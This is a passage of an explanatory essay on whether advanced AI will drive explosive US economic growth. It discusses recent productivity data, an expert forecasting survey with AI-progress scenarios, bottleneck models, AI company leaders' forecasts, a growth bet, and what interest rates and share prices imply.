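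Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Baker writes that firms in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. In the simplest growth models, capital that replaces labour gets cheaper as the economy produces more of it, but demand for chips is currently growing faster than supply.

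Furman's simulation leaves out the productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are starting to appear but are "debatable and not large". A rough calculation also suggests that they are small. Korinek and colleagues' assumptions imply that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If it cut the time spent on that work by 30 percent, it was saving about 0.4 percent of all working hours. That would be the total gain since chatbots became popular, and it is only slightly larger than the latest revision to a single year's productivity growth.

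Productivity also rises for reasons unrelated to AI, for example when demand picks up and firms get more work out of their existing staff. Third-quarter output grew quickly while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, which fits both this explanation and AI doing some of the work. *Upward Revision in GDP* (Chinn, 2026) reports a forecast that growth would slow to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter.

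Nearly all the views about AGI are compatible with these figures. Karpathy expects about 2 percent growth even with AGI, the Anthropic Institute's scenarios hardly differ before 2028, and growth becomes explosive in the models only if AI can replace workers broadly. Soto and colleagues note that investment and adoption usually come before measurable productivity gains. We should therefore expect weak figures at this stage whether AI's eventual effect is large or small.

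### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

The statistics can't settle the question, but surveys can show what well-informed people expect AGI to do to growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

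Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of US growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49. Participants gave an overall forecast and then separate ones for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and its robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
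- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do research in months or days that used to take years, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The rapid scenario is close to AGI with physical work included, although it covers only "most" tasks. On average, economists gave it a 14 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for the moderate scenario and 39 percent for the slow one. The table shows the median growth forecasts, with the typical 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in brackets.

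| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The overall forecasts are a little above Karpathy's 2 percent. Doubts about AI's progress explain little of this caution, because even in the rapid scenario no group's median is close to Patel's 20 percent. Judging by their answers, economists would raise their long-run forecast by only 1 percentage point if they became certain of the rapid scenario.

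In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute calculates that annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent would still make the US economy 25 percent larger by 2050. Economists also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario. If labour's share of income is 0.6, this fall would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, so they expect somewhat more from AI than their GDP forecasts suggest.

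The samples are small, and participants may differ from those who declined. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Two of the 69 economists came from the study's list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited, which changed the results little. But weighting cannot correct for views on AI that made people more or less willing to take part.

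### Are these forecasts too low?

Cunningham objects that 3 or 4 percent growth is too low for the world the rapid scenario describes. In his example, 100 million AI workers, doubling in number every year, produce 24 percent growth in the first year even if capital stays fixed.

Timing partly explains the 2025–29 forecasts. The rapid scenario only requires AI to reach the specified abilities by the end of 2030, so the economy might have little or no time to use them before the forecast period ends. The 2045–49 forecasts bear more directly on what AGI would do, but they could still miss a boom between the two periods. Someone who expected 10 percent growth throughout the 2030s and 3.5 percent afterwards would give the same forecasts for both periods as someone who expected no boom.

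Karger and colleagues also told participants that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In the task model, AI that only matches a worker's cost does not raise output much.

Bottlenecks can account for much of the rest. Suppose machines become infinitely productive over 20 years at tasks that earn half of all income, while the amount of other work stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, output rises by about 35 percent, which adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If the automated tasks earn 80 percent of income, output doubles and annual growth rises by 3.5 points. The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent is reasonable if tasks are hard to substitute for one another and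 people keep a large share of them.

The economists gave similar reasons. Some pointed to slow adoption, construction times and work that still needs people. Others expected ageing populations, less immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset some of AI's gains. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

Still, 3.5 percent seems low for this scenario. By 2045 AI would have had these abilities for about 15 years, so slow adoption would explain much less. Shortening research from years to days should also speed up technology considerably, unless experiments and factories hold it back. In the earlier example with a return to research of one-third, a tenfold increase in research effort raises average growth to about 5 percent for 15 years. The AI experts' median of 5.3 percent fits the scenario better, though it also requires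 strong bottlenecks.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about how capable AI will become, while mostly agreeing on the economics. Karger and colleagues instead found that most of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economists' ranges widen for the same reason. For 2025–29, their combined forecasts run from 0.7 to 4.6 percent overall, and from 1.2 to 6.4 percent if progress is rapid.

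This does not prove Cunningham wrong about AGI as he defines it, because the rapid scenario leaves some tasks to people. Participants may have imagined different numbers of these tasks, so even two who gave the scenario the same probability could have had quite different AIs in mind.

Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, whose own models allow for much faster growth, co-wrote the study. The survey reports what participants believe but doesn't model how AI abilities affect output, so it can't show which participants are right about the economics.

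### Company leaders and a bet

Leaders of AI companies expect much more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, has forecast a US economy of $44 trillion by 2030.

Clark's forecast is less extreme than it sounds. Furman's figures imply that US GDP is now about $33 or $34 trillion a year, so reaching $44 trillion by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 6.5 percent a year. If the forecast is in 2030 dollars, that growth includes inflation. Current-dollar GDP was already growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. With inflation at 2.5 percent, real growth would need to be only about 4 percent, close to what the survey's AI experts expect for 2025–29 if progress is rapid. If Clark means today's dollars, real growth would have to be about 6.5 percent.

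If GDP began growing now at Amodei's 10 to 15 percent a year, it would reach $50 to $61 trillion in today's dollars by the end of 2030.

Both men have a financial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy, because that belief helps their company raise money and sell its products. They also see models before the public does, which could make them better informed about what AI will soon be able to do. Early access helps them less in predicting how hospitals, builders and regulators will respond, and the survey suggests that most of the disagreement is about those responses. The survey's AI experts include 27 people from AI companies, but the group's median forecast for 2045–49 is only 5.3 percent even if AI progress is rapid.

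A bet gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Moll loses his if US real GDP per person grows 15 percent in even one year through 2033, so the bet is about how high growth will peak, not how long it will last. The United States has grown this fast before, passing 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943 as the war put idle factories and workers to use.

The condition is still strict. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030. If the population grew by half a percent that year, GDP per person would rise by 14.8 percent, and Moll would narrowly win. If growth climbed by the same amount each year from 2 percent in 2026 to 15 percent in 2033, it would already be close to 6 percent in 2028. So unless growth jumps suddenly, the likely winner should be fairly clear several years before the bet ends.

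Even an honest bet can understate how likely the bettor thinks explosive growth is. Someone who bets on explosive growth gets paid in a world where most investors are much richer and value an extra $1,000 less, so they would need better odds than their probability estimate alone would justify.

### What interest rates imply

The same reasoning applies to lending. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would like to borrow against their future income. Interest rates must then rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the standard model:

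real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth of consumption

Here ρ measures impatience and η measures the dislike of uneven consumption, as in Korinek and Suh's model. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year implies a real interest rate of about 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies a rate of about 31 percent.

If investors expected an explosion in growth some years away, it would affect the interest rate on a ten-year bond today. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year for seven years and by 30 percent a year for the next three. If investors were sure of this, the ten-year rate would be almost 11 percent. If they gave it a 10 percent chance and otherwise expected 2 percent growth throughout, the rate would be about half a percentage point higher than if they were sure of 2 percent growth.

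Baker reports that the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 1 percentage point in the year to October 2026. In this example, an 18 percent chance of explosive growth would raise the rate by the same amount. But Baker gives two mundane explanations. Most commentators attribute the rise to heavy spending on AI, which increases competition for savings. Baker is not sure they are right, and mentions research suggesting that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own interest rate higher.

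Inflation makes the rise even harder to interpret, because the model concerns interest rates after inflation. Brown reports that consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher in October than a year earlier, and Reuters reports that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December. Some of the rise may therefore reflect higher expected inflation.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that fear of a catastrophe would also push interest rates up, since people who do not expect to live long have little reason to save. Low rates are therefore evidence against both an AI boom and an AI disaster, provided investors have thought about them, but high rates would be consistent with either.

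The argument is weaker if most people do not expect to share in the growth. A worker who thinks AI will take their job may save more, which pushes interest rates down. If the gains go mainly to people who already own a lot of capital, average consumption could soar while most savers prepare for hard times.

Share prices are a more optimistic sign. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled, while that of other companies rose by about half. This shows that investors expect large profits from AI, but those profits could come from a bigger economy or from income that would otherwise have gone to workers or other firms.

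### Have forecasters been too cautious?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI forecasts with actual outcomes and concluded that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. This suggests that the survey's economists may have given too little weight to the rapid scenario and too much to the slow one.

The same forecasters have not obviously underestimated GDP growth. Every expert group predicted average growth of 2.5 percent for 2025–29, and the economy grew by 2.2 percent over the latest four quarters, even though AI improved faster than most of the forecasters expected. One year is too short to judge a five-year average, but it shows that AI can improve faster than expected without immediately pushing growth above forecasts.

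If the conditional forecasts are right, even certainty about rapid AI progress would raise the superforecasters' median forecast of GDP growth for 2045–49 only from 2.5 to 4 percent. For that forecast to be off by 10 points, they would have to be badly wrong about how such AI affects the economy, as well as about how fast AI progresses. Their record is little help in judging their view of the economic effects, because nobody has yet been able to test a growth forecast in a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks.
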